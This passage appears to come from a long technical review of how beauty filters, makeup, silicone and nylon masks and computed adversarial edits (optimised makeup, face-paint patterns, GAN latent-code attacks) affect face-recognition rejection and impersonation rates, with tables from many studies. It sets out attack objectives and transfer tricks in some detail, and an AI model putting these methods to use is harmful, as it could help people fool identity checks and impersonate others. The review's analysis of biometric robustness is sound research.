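| Instagram | 22% | 1.5% | 39% | 3.3% |
| Snapchat | 76% | 39% | 85% | 50% |
| Meitu | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Pitu | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

These percentages are an inference. Ozturk and colleagues print the first Instagram figure as "0.217%", but the numbers make sense only as proportions, so 0.217 means 22%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier worked example, a d-prime of 4.59 puts the same-person average 4.59 − 3.72 = 0.87 standard deviations above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. About 19% of same-person scores then fall below that threshold. For an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives 37%, close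 to the printed 0.393.

The Meitu figures also suggest that the printed values are not percentages. If the printed 0.003 were a percentage, it would mean about one rejection in all 30,000 test comparisons, and a single rejection could not produce a standard deviation as small as the 0.002 printed beside it.

The repair removed more than 90% of the false rejections for Instagram filters. A linear map could not have done this if the filters had destroyed the identity information in the embeddings. The filters must have shifted most people's embeddings in a similar way, which the map could learn to reverse. The repair worked less well for Snapchat filters, where the repaired embeddings still failed to match about 40% of the time.

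The method needs before-and-after pictures for every filter it corrects. Ozturk and colleagues tested it on new people but not on new filters, and an app would also have to recognise which filter a customer had used. An edit fitted to one person's face would be even harder to reverse, because there would be no shift shared across faces for the method to learn.

For the mild filters, a bell curve predicts too few rejections. The five most harmful Meitu filters had an average d-prime of 8.69, which would imply less than one rejection in a million, but the measured rate was about three in a thousand. Some same-person scores were evidently much lower than a bell curve would predict. The filters may not have caused all of these rejections, since Ozturk and colleagues give no rate for the unfiltered photos.

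### Why earlier studies disagree

In *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) found that beauty filters reduced face recognition accuracy only slightly. Their software, which Ozturk and colleagues later used, runs a social media app on a simulated phone and feeds it existing photographs as if they came from the camera. They applied eight popular Instagram filters to Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard collection of celebrity photographs. These filters smooth the skin, enlarge the lips and slim the nose. Three modern networks classified about 99.8% of unfiltered pairs correctly. Accuracy was between 98.1% and 99.7% with seven of the filters, and about 96% with the eighth, "big city life".

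This last fall in accuracy, from 99.8% to 96%, is more serious than it looks, because the networks made about twenty times as many errors. Accuracy also combines false matches and false non-matches at a threshold that suits the test, so it doesn't show how many customers an app would reject at a strict threshold. The standard test has only 3,000 pairs of strangers, too few to measure an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

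Riccio and colleagues also filtered both photos in each pair, so they did not test the most important case for a selfie check, in which only one photo has a filter. In a separate experiment with a more diverse set of faces, they found that beauty filters made the embeddings of different faces more alike, sometimes as much as blurring the pictures did. This fits Ozturk and colleagues' finding that using the same filter on both photos mainly affects match scores between photos of different people.

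Hedman, Skepetzis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition*, did compare filtered photos with unfiltered ones. They used nine Instagram filters that change contrast and lighting, and four that put something on the face. The table shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common:

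| Filter on the new photo | Smaller network (ResNet34) | Larger network (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Instagram colour filters | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Dog nose | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Transparent glasses | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Dark glasses, 95% opaque | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Dark glasses, fully opaque | 14.4% | 5.0% |

The colour filters barely affected recognition, as in the later study, and covering the eyes reduced it most. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of filter. The larger network did better with a dog-nose filter than the smaller one did with no filter, but it was also trained on more photographs, so its size may not be the only reason.

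Botezatu, Ibsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fun Selfie Filters in Face Recognition*, seem to contradict this, because they found covered noses and mouths more harmful than covered eyes. They tested ten filters, such as animal faces and masks, on an ArcFace network and an unnamed commercial product. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the rates were as follows:

| Part of the face most affected | ArcFace: false rejections | Commercial product: false rejections | Commercial product: photos it could not process |
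|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.9% | 1.9% | 20.7% |
| Mouth | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Nose | 8.8% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| Whole face | 94.8% | 82.9% | 29.0% |

The last column explains part of the conflict. The commercial product could not process a fifth of the photos with eye filters, and those photos are not counted in its false rejections. Both kinds of failure stop the customer, and together they stopped about 22% of attempts with eye filters, more than twice as many as with nose filters.

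ArcFace did not have this problem, but the filters were also different. Two of the three eye filters that Botezatu and colleagues used changed little of the face, whereas the dark glasses in the other study hid the eyes almost completely. Both studies found that covering the nose hurts matching. Ozturk and colleagues say that Hedman and colleagues found little effect from covering the mouth, but the Hedman study had no mouth filter. Its closest was the dog nose, which more than tripled the smaller network's error rate.

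Botezatu and colleagues also found that harm rose steeply with coverage. ArcFace rejected 0.2% of photos with low-coverage filters, 9.4% with medium coverage and 73% with high coverage. This is compatible with the finding that the number of changed pixels does not predict harm. They measured coverage as the average change in brightness within the face, and all their filters covered part of the face, so a larger change usually meant that more of it was hidden. The sample of 125 filters also included many that recoloured the whole picture and hid nothing.

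Software can also restore a picture better when an edit alters a feature than when it hides it. Hedman and colleagues trained a network to remove the dark glasses. When the glasses were 95% opaque, enough of the eyes remained in the pixel values for the smaller network's error rate to fall from 12.5% to 6.0%. When they were fully opaque, the restoration network had to generate the eyes without that information, and the error rate stayed at 14.4%.

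### Everyday cosmetics

Makeup is harder to study than filters because researchers cannot quickly apply the same look to thousands of people. *Can facial cosmetics affect the matching accuracy of face recognition systems?* (Dantcheva, Chen and Ross, 2012) was the first study of makeup worn without intent to deceive, according to *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021). Hedman and colleagues report that the 2012 study used two sets of photographs of white women. One set came from before-and-after YouTube tutorials, mostly about eye makeup, and the other had lipstick, eye makeup or a full face of makeup added by computer.

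A commercial product and two methods based on hand-designed measures of skin texture all made more errors when the person wore makeup in one of the photos. An article on the work for SPIE, a professional society for optics, reports that eye makeup had the largest effect. It also reports that makeup impaired matchers that used grey images, so colour alone cannot explain the errors. Makeup also changes the contrast around the eyes and the apparent outline of the lips.

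Those matchers predate today's neural networks, and their error rates are a poor guide to how current products perform. Research on cosmetic surgery shows how quickly such results can become outdated. *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) listed surgery, along with makeup and retouching, as a possible cause of errors. A year later, Rathgeb and other colleagues found that surgery affected modern systems less than the first studies had suggested.

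Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) provide the newest measurements of makeup's effects in *CounterFace*, a dataset whose latest version appeared at a conference in June 2026. They generated faces by computer and changed one feature at a time, with up to 75 pairs of pictures for each feature and demographic group. They used other AI models to check that only the intended feature had changed. For 95% of the pairs, most survey respondents thought both pictures showed the same person.

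The table shows how often four of the six tested systems rejected a face after heavy makeup was added or removed. Rekognition is Amazon's commercial service, and FaceNet is the oldest of the four. The false match rate was 1 in 1,000, which is less strict than a phone's.

| Group | Rekognition | AdaFace | MagFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
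| East Asian men | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| East Asian women | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Black women | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indian men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Indian women | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Heavy makeup was a minor problem for the newer systems compared with sunglasses, which made AdaFace reject 48% of East Asian women and 39% of East Asian men. However, having no failures in 75 pairs shows only that the true failure rate is probably below about 2%, according to the formula that FIDO's laboratories use. Both pictures in each pair also came from the same generated face, with the same pose and light. At a real login, pose and light can differ too, and a score that makeup has already lowered can fall less before the system rejects the user.

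A second set of generated pictures suggests that makeup can remove much of that margin. In *FFHQ-Makeup* (2025), the average ArcFace similarity between a bare face and the same face with computer-generated makeup was 0.59. For two earlier datasets of this kind, it was about 0.50. The surveillance system City Sentinel, whose threshold is 0.35, would still accept an average pair. But Ramesh and colleagues set a threshold of 0.55 for their version of ArcFace, which is close to these averages. The two networks may score faces differently, and generating the pictures probably also lowered the similarity, so makeup alone would lower it less than these figures imply.

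Face paint gives a rough idea of how changes heavier than ordinary makeup affect face recognition. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, collected 500 pairs of real photographs of people with and without paint or tattoos. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, neither ArcFace nor a commercial product rejected anyone whose paint or tattoos covered less than a third of the face. When they covered more than two thirds, ArcFace rejected 13% and the commercial product 10%. ArcFace also could not process 20% of these heavily covered photos, and the commercial product could not process 11%. Foundation may cover the whole face too, but it hides far less than paint.

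### Who gets rejected

In the tests by Ramesh and colleagues, most of the rejections after heavy makeup were of men. This is probably because the training data contains few photographs of men in heavy makeup, so the networks have had less chance to learn that makeup doesn't change a man's identity. Ramesh and colleagues suggest the same explanation for beards on East Asian men, which caused more errors than beards on other men in all six systems.

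Women may still bear most of the false rejections in practice, because far more women than men wear makeup. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why matchers reject women more often than men. They tested two research networks and a commercial product on police-style portraits of white and African-American people and on a web collection of Asian celebrities. One of the networks was trained on equal numbers of men and women, but it still rejected women more often.

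Hair explained much of the gap between women's and men's false rejection rates. Women's hairstyles more often hide the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces are smaller on average, so their pictures show less of the face. Albiero and colleagues masked the outer part of every picture and paired each woman's photo with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. In the portraits, the women's false rejection rate was then about the same as the men's or slightly lower. Among the Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close.

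They then balanced the samples so that equal numbers of men's and women's photos showed makeup. This lowered the rate for white women further and narrowed the remaining gap among the celebrities. Makeup therefore seems to account for some of the difference, though probably less than hair and face shape. The evidence is indirect because balancing also removed almost half the photos, and the labelling software recorded only whether makeup was present, not how much there was or whether it differed between two photos of the same person.

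Ozturk and colleagues found that filters reduced d-prime about as much for men as for women, but they applied every filter equally to both. If women use filters that impair matching more often than men do, they will still get more of the rejections.

How often a person changes their look may matter more than how much makeup they wear. Ibsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Eckert and others in which software identified people better when both photos showed makeup than when only one did. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar effect in searches through many people's photos, where adding sunglasses to the stored photos recovered much of the accuracy lost when the person wore sunglasses in the new photo. Somebody who wears the same makeup every day, including the day they enrol, should have less trouble than somebody who wears it only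 occasionally. A phone that updates its stored template can adapt to occasional makeup, which isn't possible when a selfie is checked against an old passport photo.

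## Makeup worn to fool a face matcher

People who want to deceive a face matcher can use makeup to copy someone else's features or to look decades older. They can also use a computer to find the colours that would disrupt the match most.

### Makeup artists as impersonators

Some makeup artists post videos of themselves made up as celebrities. In 2017, Chen and colleagues used pictures from such videos to build Makeup Induced Face Spoofing (MIFS), a collection that shows each person before and after the makeup, along with the person they were imitating. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) used a commercial matcher to compare the faces in makeup with the faces they imitated. The paper reports 428 comparisons and 117 people, although 428 would fit four comparisons for each of 107 people.

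At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the matcher accepted 27 of the 428, or 6.3%. Strangers without makeup would match 0.1% of the time, so the makeup raised the chance about sixtyfold. Most of the imitations still scored low. The average was 0.17, compared with 0.06 for strangers and 0.95 for two photos of the same person.

Drozdowski and others from the same laboratory then looked for better artists. For *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, they collected 54 sharp, frontal pictures in which seven artists imitated other people. They also compared artists in makeup with their own bare faces, to see how well the makeup hid them, and did the same for people wearing ordinary makeup. The table shows the results from commercial matchers, which may not be the same product in both studies:

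| FMR | MIFS: accepted as the target | Skilled artists: accepted as the target | Skilled artists: not recognised as themselves | Ordinary makeup: not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1% | 53.7% | 89.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 20.4% | 97.7% | 7.5% |

An ArcFace network accepted about as many of the skilled artists' imitations as the commercial matcher did at the two looser settings, but only 37% at 1 in 10,000 and 10% at 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100, it failed to recognise the artists themselves in 41% of comparisons, against 71% for the commercial matcher.

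The 0% for MIFS is weaker evidence than it looks. Rathgeb and colleagues set their thresholds using 144,032 comparisons between strangers, so the strictest threshold depended on only one or two scores. That threshold was probably too strict, because it also rejected 6.3% of genuine pairs. The later study used about five million comparisons between strangers, and its matcher rejected only 0.08% of genuine pairs at the same nominal false match rate.

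The figures for the skilled artists have a different weakness, which is that artists presumably post their successes and can choose the light, the angle and the person they imitate. Seven people are also a small sample, however many pictures each contributes. The 54% at 1 in 10,000 therefore shows what a few very good artists can achieve in their best pictures, and a thief with a makeup kit would do much worse. Rathgeb and others found results in between on Disguised Faces in the Wild, a collection from the web that includes some impersonators, with success rates of up to 20% at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

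The studies disagree on how much an initial resemblance to the target helps. Earlier work found that impersonators did better if they shared the target's sex, age or facial proportions. Drozdowski and colleagues found that the seven artists' bare faces scored no higher against their targets than a stranger's would, and that some artists successfully imitated people of the other sex. They concluded that skill matters much more than initial resemblance. Both findings could be true, since a very skilled artist may be able to hide differences that an average one cannot.

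These were all comparisons between existing pictures, but makeup has also fooled a live system. At a spoofing contest in 2013, a female researcher used it to pass as a man. Her success is weak evidence about today's matchers, which work differently.

### Ageing makeup, prosthetics and masks

Makeup can also hide someone without making them look like anyone in particular. Professional artists made people look much older for a collection called Age Induced Makeup. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* reports that an open-source matcher's scores for the same person fell by about 15%.

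A fall of this size matters more when searching for a banned user than when unlocking a phone. In the invented example from the first section, it would lower the phone owner's average score from 0.60 to 0.51. The phone would then reject its owner about once in 250 tries instead of once in 13,000, which the owner would hardly notice. But a company searching a million accounts for a banned user would miss that person about 35% of the time instead of 7%, because its threshold is much stricter.

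Cosmetics mostly change colour and shading. Latex and silicone can also change the shape of the face, either as pieces glued to the skin or as a complete mask of another person. Such masks take preparation, and each one in Idiap Research Institute's *Custom Silicone Mask Attack Dataset* (2018) cost about $4,000.

In *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) tested commercial face recognition systems with silicone masks of eight real people. At a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, the systems accepted at most 28% of the attempts, and at 1 in 10,000 they rejected the masks, according to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026). The skilled makeup artists did better at both settings. Evidently, even an expensive copy of a face doesn't guarantee a match, but the comparison doesn't prove that makeup works better than silicone,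 because the systems and the choice of pictures differed.

Later tests cover more materials. *OODFace* (2024) compared five masks, from printed paper to close-fitting silicone, and found that a matcher's vulnerability depended on the material. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) used 28 nylon masks ordered from a commercial seller, so an attacker no longer has to make this kind of disguise.

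Researchers have also used computers to design prosthetics. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a method called AT3D, which calculates the shape and surface of an object that the attacker 3D-prints and wears on the face. The program adjusts the few numbers that describe a face in a standard 3D model, rather than each point of the object separately. This makes the search faster and the result more likely to work on other matchers.

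### Makeup computed to hide a face

A makeup artist judges a likeness by eye, but a matcher may rely on different features than people do. To design computed makeup, the attacker uses a surrogate model to calculate which parts of their face most affect the match score. They then look for changes to those parts that lower the score, using only colours and placements that could pass for cosmetics. Finally, somebody applies the makeup to the attacker's face.

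*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on attacks of this general kind, including printed glasses, stickers and projected light. It lists several difficulties that an attack on a digital image avoids: the change has to look natural, survive the steps from screen to face and from face to camera, and work on a matcher that the attacker cannot inspect. Makeup added only to digital images, as in *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025), does not have to be applied to a real face.

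The best-controlled experiment with natural-looking makeup is in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021). The volunteers were ten men and ten women in their twenties. FaceNet was the surrogate, and a large ArcFace network was the system under attack.

The researchers reversed FaceNet's training rule to find the areas of each volunteer's face where changes would push a photograph away from that person's other pictures and towards a stranger's. They added makeup to those areas in a virtual makeup app, repeating the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the volunteer. They limited themselves to eye shadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows, all in everyday colours.

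For comparison, the researchers gave each volunteer a random makeup design of similar or greater intensity. In the digital pictures, ArcFace recognised all 20 people with the random makeup and none with the computed makeup, even though the computed makeup was slightly fainter on average.

A makeup artist then copied both designs onto the volunteers' faces. Each volunteer walked down a corridor three times, past two cameras connected to the ArcFace system. The table shows the share of video frames in which the system identified them, out of all the frames in which it detected a face:

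| | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

A walk produced roughly a hundred usable frames, so 1.22% is about one frame per walk. The system raised an alert only after seven matching frames.

The random makeup makes this result convincing, because without it, any heavy makeup might seem enough to hide the volunteers. The effect of random makeup varied a lot from person to person. It cut one woman's recognition rate from 35% to 4%, but the system recognised another woman slightly more often with it than without. Given this variation, and with only 20 volunteers and one walk per design, the averages for random makeup are rough, but the gap between 34% and 1% is too large to be due to chance.

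However, the experiment tested dodging under surveillance, where conditions are very different from those at a login. The volunteers were walking past cameras, and the system missed them in more than half of the frames even without makeup. Somebody unlocking a phone holds still, looks into the camera and can try again. More importantly, dodging is no use at a login, and Guetta and colleagues did not test whether the makeup would get anyone into somebody else's account.

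The result is more relevant to a banned user who wants to open a new account. But that user submits a clear selfie, which gives the matcher more information than a video frame filmed in a corridor.

### One painted pattern for every face

A newer experiment shows how much good pictures help the matcher. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested face-paint patterns that anyone could copy, meant to protect people from surveillance at events such as protests. The patterns were bold stripes and chevrons, which nobody would mistake for ordinary makeup. A program adjusted only the colours, width and angle of each pattern until the pattern disrupted a surrogate matcher across many faces. Volunteers therefore did not need individual designs, and painting a pattern took five to ten minutes.

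The team photographed 20 people with no paint, a random pattern and two computed ones, in five poses and at two distances. They took 1,120 pictures in all and tested ten networks. The table shows the accuracy in recognising that two pictures showed the same person, for the more effective of the computed patterns:

| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (average of two versions) | 99.1% | 90.4% | 52.0% |
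| ResNet with 50 layers | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| ResNet with 100 layers | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Transformers, a newer design (average of three) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern, again used as a control, lowered the average recognition rate by about five percentage points, while the computed chevrons lowered it by 19, so the computation mattered. But the strongest networks still recognised most people wearing the chevrons. In computer-generated pictures, the same chevrons had lowered the average to 26%, so much of the effect disappeared on real skin.

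The 100-layer network is the same type as the one that failed almost completely in the corridor. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Guetta and colleagues computed a separate design for each face, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues used one for everybody, and Wang and colleagues note that universal changes generally succeed less often. The 2026 pictures were also sharp and evenly lit, and the team took all of a person's pictures on the same day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint lowered the scores noticeably, but often not below the threshold. In the corridor, the scores were probably already close to the threshold, so a smaller drop would have been enough.

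Several participants also reported that they could not unlock their own phones with Face ID while wearing a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a phone's threshold is stricter than the ones they used. This would fit the worked example in the first section, where a stricter threshold turned a modest drop in score into frequent failures. These reports are anecdotal, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues do not say how many people tried or whether the random pattern had the same effect. The reports also involve only owners who were locked out, so they give no reason to think that paint would let a stranger in.

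### Why impersonation is harder

A geometric example shows how different the two aims are. Suppose a person's new picture scores 0.60 against their own stored face and 0 against someone else's, and the threshold is 0.35. Suppose makeup then rotates the embedding by an angle φ in a random direction.

The score against the person's own face becomes about 0.60 × cos φ. It falls below the threshold of 0.35 once φ is more than about 54 degrees, almost regardless of the direction. The score against the other person becomes sin φ × *r*, where *r* measures how far the random direction points towards that person's embedding. With 512 dimensions, *r* is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044. Even if φ were 90 degrees, *r* would have to be eight times its typical size for the score to reach 0.35, which practically never happens.

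Real embeddings are less evenly spread than this, so chance matches are more common than the calculation implies. Makeup applied without any plan can dodge a matcher, but it is still very unlikely to impersonate a chosen person. A random control is therefore especially important in studies of dodging, because it separates the effect of the computation from that of makeup in general.

A stricter match threshold protects a phone or bank better against impersonators, but makes it easier for people to avoid a match. In the test of skilled artists, moving from an FMR of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 cut successful impersonations from 89% to 20%, while the share of artists who escaped recognition rose from 71% to 98%. At the loosest setting, impersonation succeeded more often than evasion. The artists had a picture of the target to copy, so they were not changing their faces at random.

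### Computed makeup that imitates someone

Computation can also supply the direction that impersonation needs. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, trained a network to draw eye shadow that makes one person's embedding resemble another's. If *F* computes an embedding, the network tries to reduce

1 − cos(*F*(target), *F*(attacker with eye shadow))

while a second network checks that the eye shadow looks real, and further terms blend it into the surrounding skin.

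An eye shadow fitted to one matcher may exploit a quirk of that matcher and fail on others. Yin and colleagues therefore used three matchers in training. At each step, they worked out a change that would help against two of them, then tested it on the third. The drawing network learned from both results, so it favoured changes that also worked on a matcher not used to choose them. They then tested the eye shadow on a fourth matcher, which they had not used in training.

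On celebrity photographs, the eye shadow succeeded for 6% to 22% of pairs, depending on which matcher was the fourth. On sharper portraits, it succeeded for 23% to 64%. Holding out a matcher added only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points compared with training on all three at once, so it explains little of this success. The thresholds were also very loose. Their false match rate was about 1 in 100 strangers without makeup, and a phone's threshold is at least a hundred times stricter.

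For the physical test, Yin and colleagues printed the eye shadow as a temporary tattoo and stuck it around the eyes of 20 people. The tattoo did better against two commercial services than printed glasses or a sticker on a hat. But a printer can reproduce fine detail that a person with a brush can't, so this test doesn't show that the eye shadow would work as real makeup. Guetta and colleagues also thought the tattoo was too conspicuous.

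Yin and colleagues report no control with ordinary eye shadow. Such a control would have been useful despite the geometry above, because ordinary eye shadow might make two faces score as more alike if the target is wearing some too. Ozturk and colleagues found this effect when they put the same filter on pictures of two strangers.

*Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) accounts for the fact that nobody can copy a makeup design exactly by hand. The researchers blurred the computed makeup before showing it to the matcher, so the search kept only designs that still worked with soft, imprecise edges. In one test, an attacker applied the makeup by hand, and the matcher no longer recognised him in any frame of the video. It misidentified him as one particular colleague in 34% of the frames.

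The blurring is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The matcher only had to tell eight laboratory colleagues apart, Lin and colleagues had full access to it, and some of their attempts to imitate a chosen colleague failed. They also report no comparison with random makeup. In the text, they give 84% and 96% as the attack's accuracy, but according to a caption, these figures are how often the matcher classified the attacker as himself, so they are not success rates.

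An, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *ImU*, came closest to impersonation with real cosmetics. They used a generative model to search for one style change that worked in several pictures of the attacker from different angles. Cosmetology students then applied it as makeup, photographed the result, compared it with the computed version and corrected the differences. In one case, the researchers targeted a classifier they had trained on eight people through a commercial service. Its confidence that the attacker was the target rose from 1–3% to 92–98%.

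The demonstration is impressive, but An and colleagues show only a few physical cases and report no control with random makeup. A classifier that chooses among eight people is also easier to fool than a one-to-one check with a strict threshold.

In their larger digital tests, success depended heavily on the choice of target. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker imitated people from the fifth of the database that the classifier already rated most similar to them, but only about 44% of the time across all possible targets. A thief with a stolen phone has to imitate its owner, whereas a fraudster with many stolen identity documents can pick the one whose photograph looks most like them, so the makeup has to change their appearance less.

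## Facial edits computed by generative models

Makeup mostly changes the colours on a face. A generative model, a neural network that draws images, can also change the face's age, pose, expression and lighting. A computer can search through the images the model can produce for one that a face matcher gets wrong. An and colleagues used such a model to design the makeup that cosmetology students copied by hand. In most of this research, though, the edited face exists only as an image file.

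### Searching among plausible faces

ArcFace takes a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, which contains 37,632 numbers. Almost any random change to those numbers looks like speckle, so an attacker who edits pixels directly has to keep the changes too small to notice. The attacker can instead change the latent code from which a generative model produces the face. A small change to the code gives a slightly different face, perhaps older or turned to one side. Every pixel may change, but the picture can still look natural because the model was trained on many photographs.

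Many of these attacks use StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its developers trained one network to generate faces and another to distinguish them from real photographs, so the first learned to produce increasingly realistic faces.

BoundStyle, an attack that Shapira and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how the search works. It starts with a photograph of the attacker and looks for the latent code from which StyleGAN would redraw it. An encoder network estimates the code, and the program refines this estimate until the redrawn face is close to the photograph. The program then adjusts the generator slightly so that the same code gives an almost exact copy.

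Adjusting the generator matters because a poor copy of a face can fail to match the original even without an attack. *CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) gives an example for a similar method. The commercial service Face++ scored the encoder's copy only 62 out of 100 against the original, but 99 after the generator was adjusted.

The program then looks for the change to the code that does the most damage:

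minimise sim(*F*(*C*(*G*(*l* + δ))), *F*(*C*(*x*ₑ))), with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

Here *l* is the latent code of the attacker's photograph, δ is the change to it, and *G* is the generator that produces a face from the changed code. As in the first section, *C* crops and aligns a picture, *F* computes its embedding, sim compares the two embeddings, and *x*ₑ is the enrolled photograph, here of the same person. ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and β is the budget, the greatest length allowed.

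The search starts from a small random δ. In each round, the program draws the face, computes its score against the enrolled photograph, calculates which change to δ would lower the score fastest, and takes a step in that direction. If δ is then longer than the budget allows, the program scales it back to the limit. With a budget of 3 and a length of 5, for example, it would multiply every entry by 3/5. Shapira and colleagues use 30 rounds because 50 made the attack barely more effective.

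This version is for dodging. For impersonation, the attacker replaces *x*ₑ with a photograph of the target, *x*ₜ, and maximises the similarity instead. Shamshad and colleagues do both at once by minimising

sim(new face, own face) − sim(new face, target's face)

which rewards the program for moving away from the person's own embedding and towards the target's.

The budget limits how far the code moves, but it does not guarantee that the face still looks like the same person. It is also meaningful only within one generator, so a budget of 3 for BoundStyle is not comparable with a budget of 3 for another attack.

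### Blending in a named attribute

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) described an early attack of this kind. It used an image editor that could add or remove any of 17 attributes, mostly hair colours and facial expressions. The editor changed one attribute in each photograph, such as turning black hair blonde. The attack then blended the edited version with the original so that a matcher would accept the result as a specific other person.

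The simplest way to blend the two versions is with a single slider that runs from black hair to blonde. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, this fooled the main test network for only one of the 1,280 people (0.08%). Qiu and colleagues then blended the versions inside the editor, with a separate setting for each position and channel of an internal layer. With full access to the matcher, this succeeded for everyone at the same FMR and for 99% of people at 1 in 10,000. A person counted as a success if any of the 17 edits worked.

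The difference between 0.08% and 100% shows that changing hair colour is not enough by itself to make the matcher mistake one person for another. The attack depends on how the change is distributed across the face, and much of that pattern has no everyday name. Qiu and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring settings, which made fine speckle less likely.

They also tested finished pictures on two commercial services, Face++ and AliYun, without using the services' responses to improve them. The table compares the success rates with those of the best pixel-noise method they tried:

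| Method | Face++, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Face++, FMR 1 in 10,000 | AliYun, FMR 1 in 1,000 | AliYun, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 48.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| Best pixel noise | 56.1% | 33.7% | 30.0% | 18.0% |

The semantic attack did clearly better on Face++, but its lead on AliYun at the stricter setting is negligible. All the AliYun results are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test pictures, so a lead of 1.5 points would be three pictures. These rates date from 2019, and the services have presumably changed since then.

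The strictness of the threshold used in the search helps explain why the attack transferred. When Qiu and colleagues stopped the search as soon as a picture passed their own network at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, between 11% and 24% of the pictures also fooled three other networks at that setting. When they continued until it passed at 1 in 10,000, between 84% and 89% did. An attacker who cannot inspect the real matcher can therefore improve the odds by meeting a stricter threshold on a surrogate network, although this usually requires a larger edit.

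### Makeup copied from another picture

Photo apps use networks that copy makeup from one picture to another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, turned such a network into an attack called AMT-GAN. It redraws a person's photograph with the makeup from a reference picture of someone else, so that face matchers identify the person as a chosen target.

Applying makeup and fooling a face matcher conflict during training. A makeup network normally learns by adding makeup to a photograph and then removing it, which should restore the original. But if the made-up picture also contains an attack, the attack may interfere with this second step and prevent the network from restoring the original. Hu and colleagues added another network that removes the attack first. To help the attack work on other matchers, they trained against several at once, as Yin and colleagues had,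 and randomly resized the pictures or added noise.

Once trained, AMT-GAN edits each new photograph in about 0.14 seconds without a new search, but a network trained for one target works only for that target.

In *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) improved the copying of makeup from a reference picture. Their system, 3DAM-GAN, fits a three-dimensional model to each face and unwraps the skin into a flat map, where the eyes and lips are always in the same place. If a hand or shadow covers one cheek in the reference picture, the system can use the makeup from the other cheek.

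Lyu and colleagues tested four networks, each time training against three and attacking the fourth. The table gives the averages for celebrity portraits. The impersonation columns show how often a picture matched the target, and the dodging columns show how often it failed to match another photograph of the same person:

| Edit | Impersonation, FMR 1 in 100 | Impersonation, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Dodging, FMR 1 in 100 | Dodging, FMR 1 in 1,000 |
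|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.7% | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| AMT-GAN | 52.1% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 65.7% |
| 3DAM-GAN | 67.0% | 36.1% | 67.1% | 86.2% |

The stricter FMR roughly halved the impersonation rates and raised the dodging rates, as with the skilled makeup artists. Phones and banks use settings at least ten times stricter than that. The matchers were also weak by current standards, since they rejected almost 16% of unedited genuine pairs at the stricter setting.

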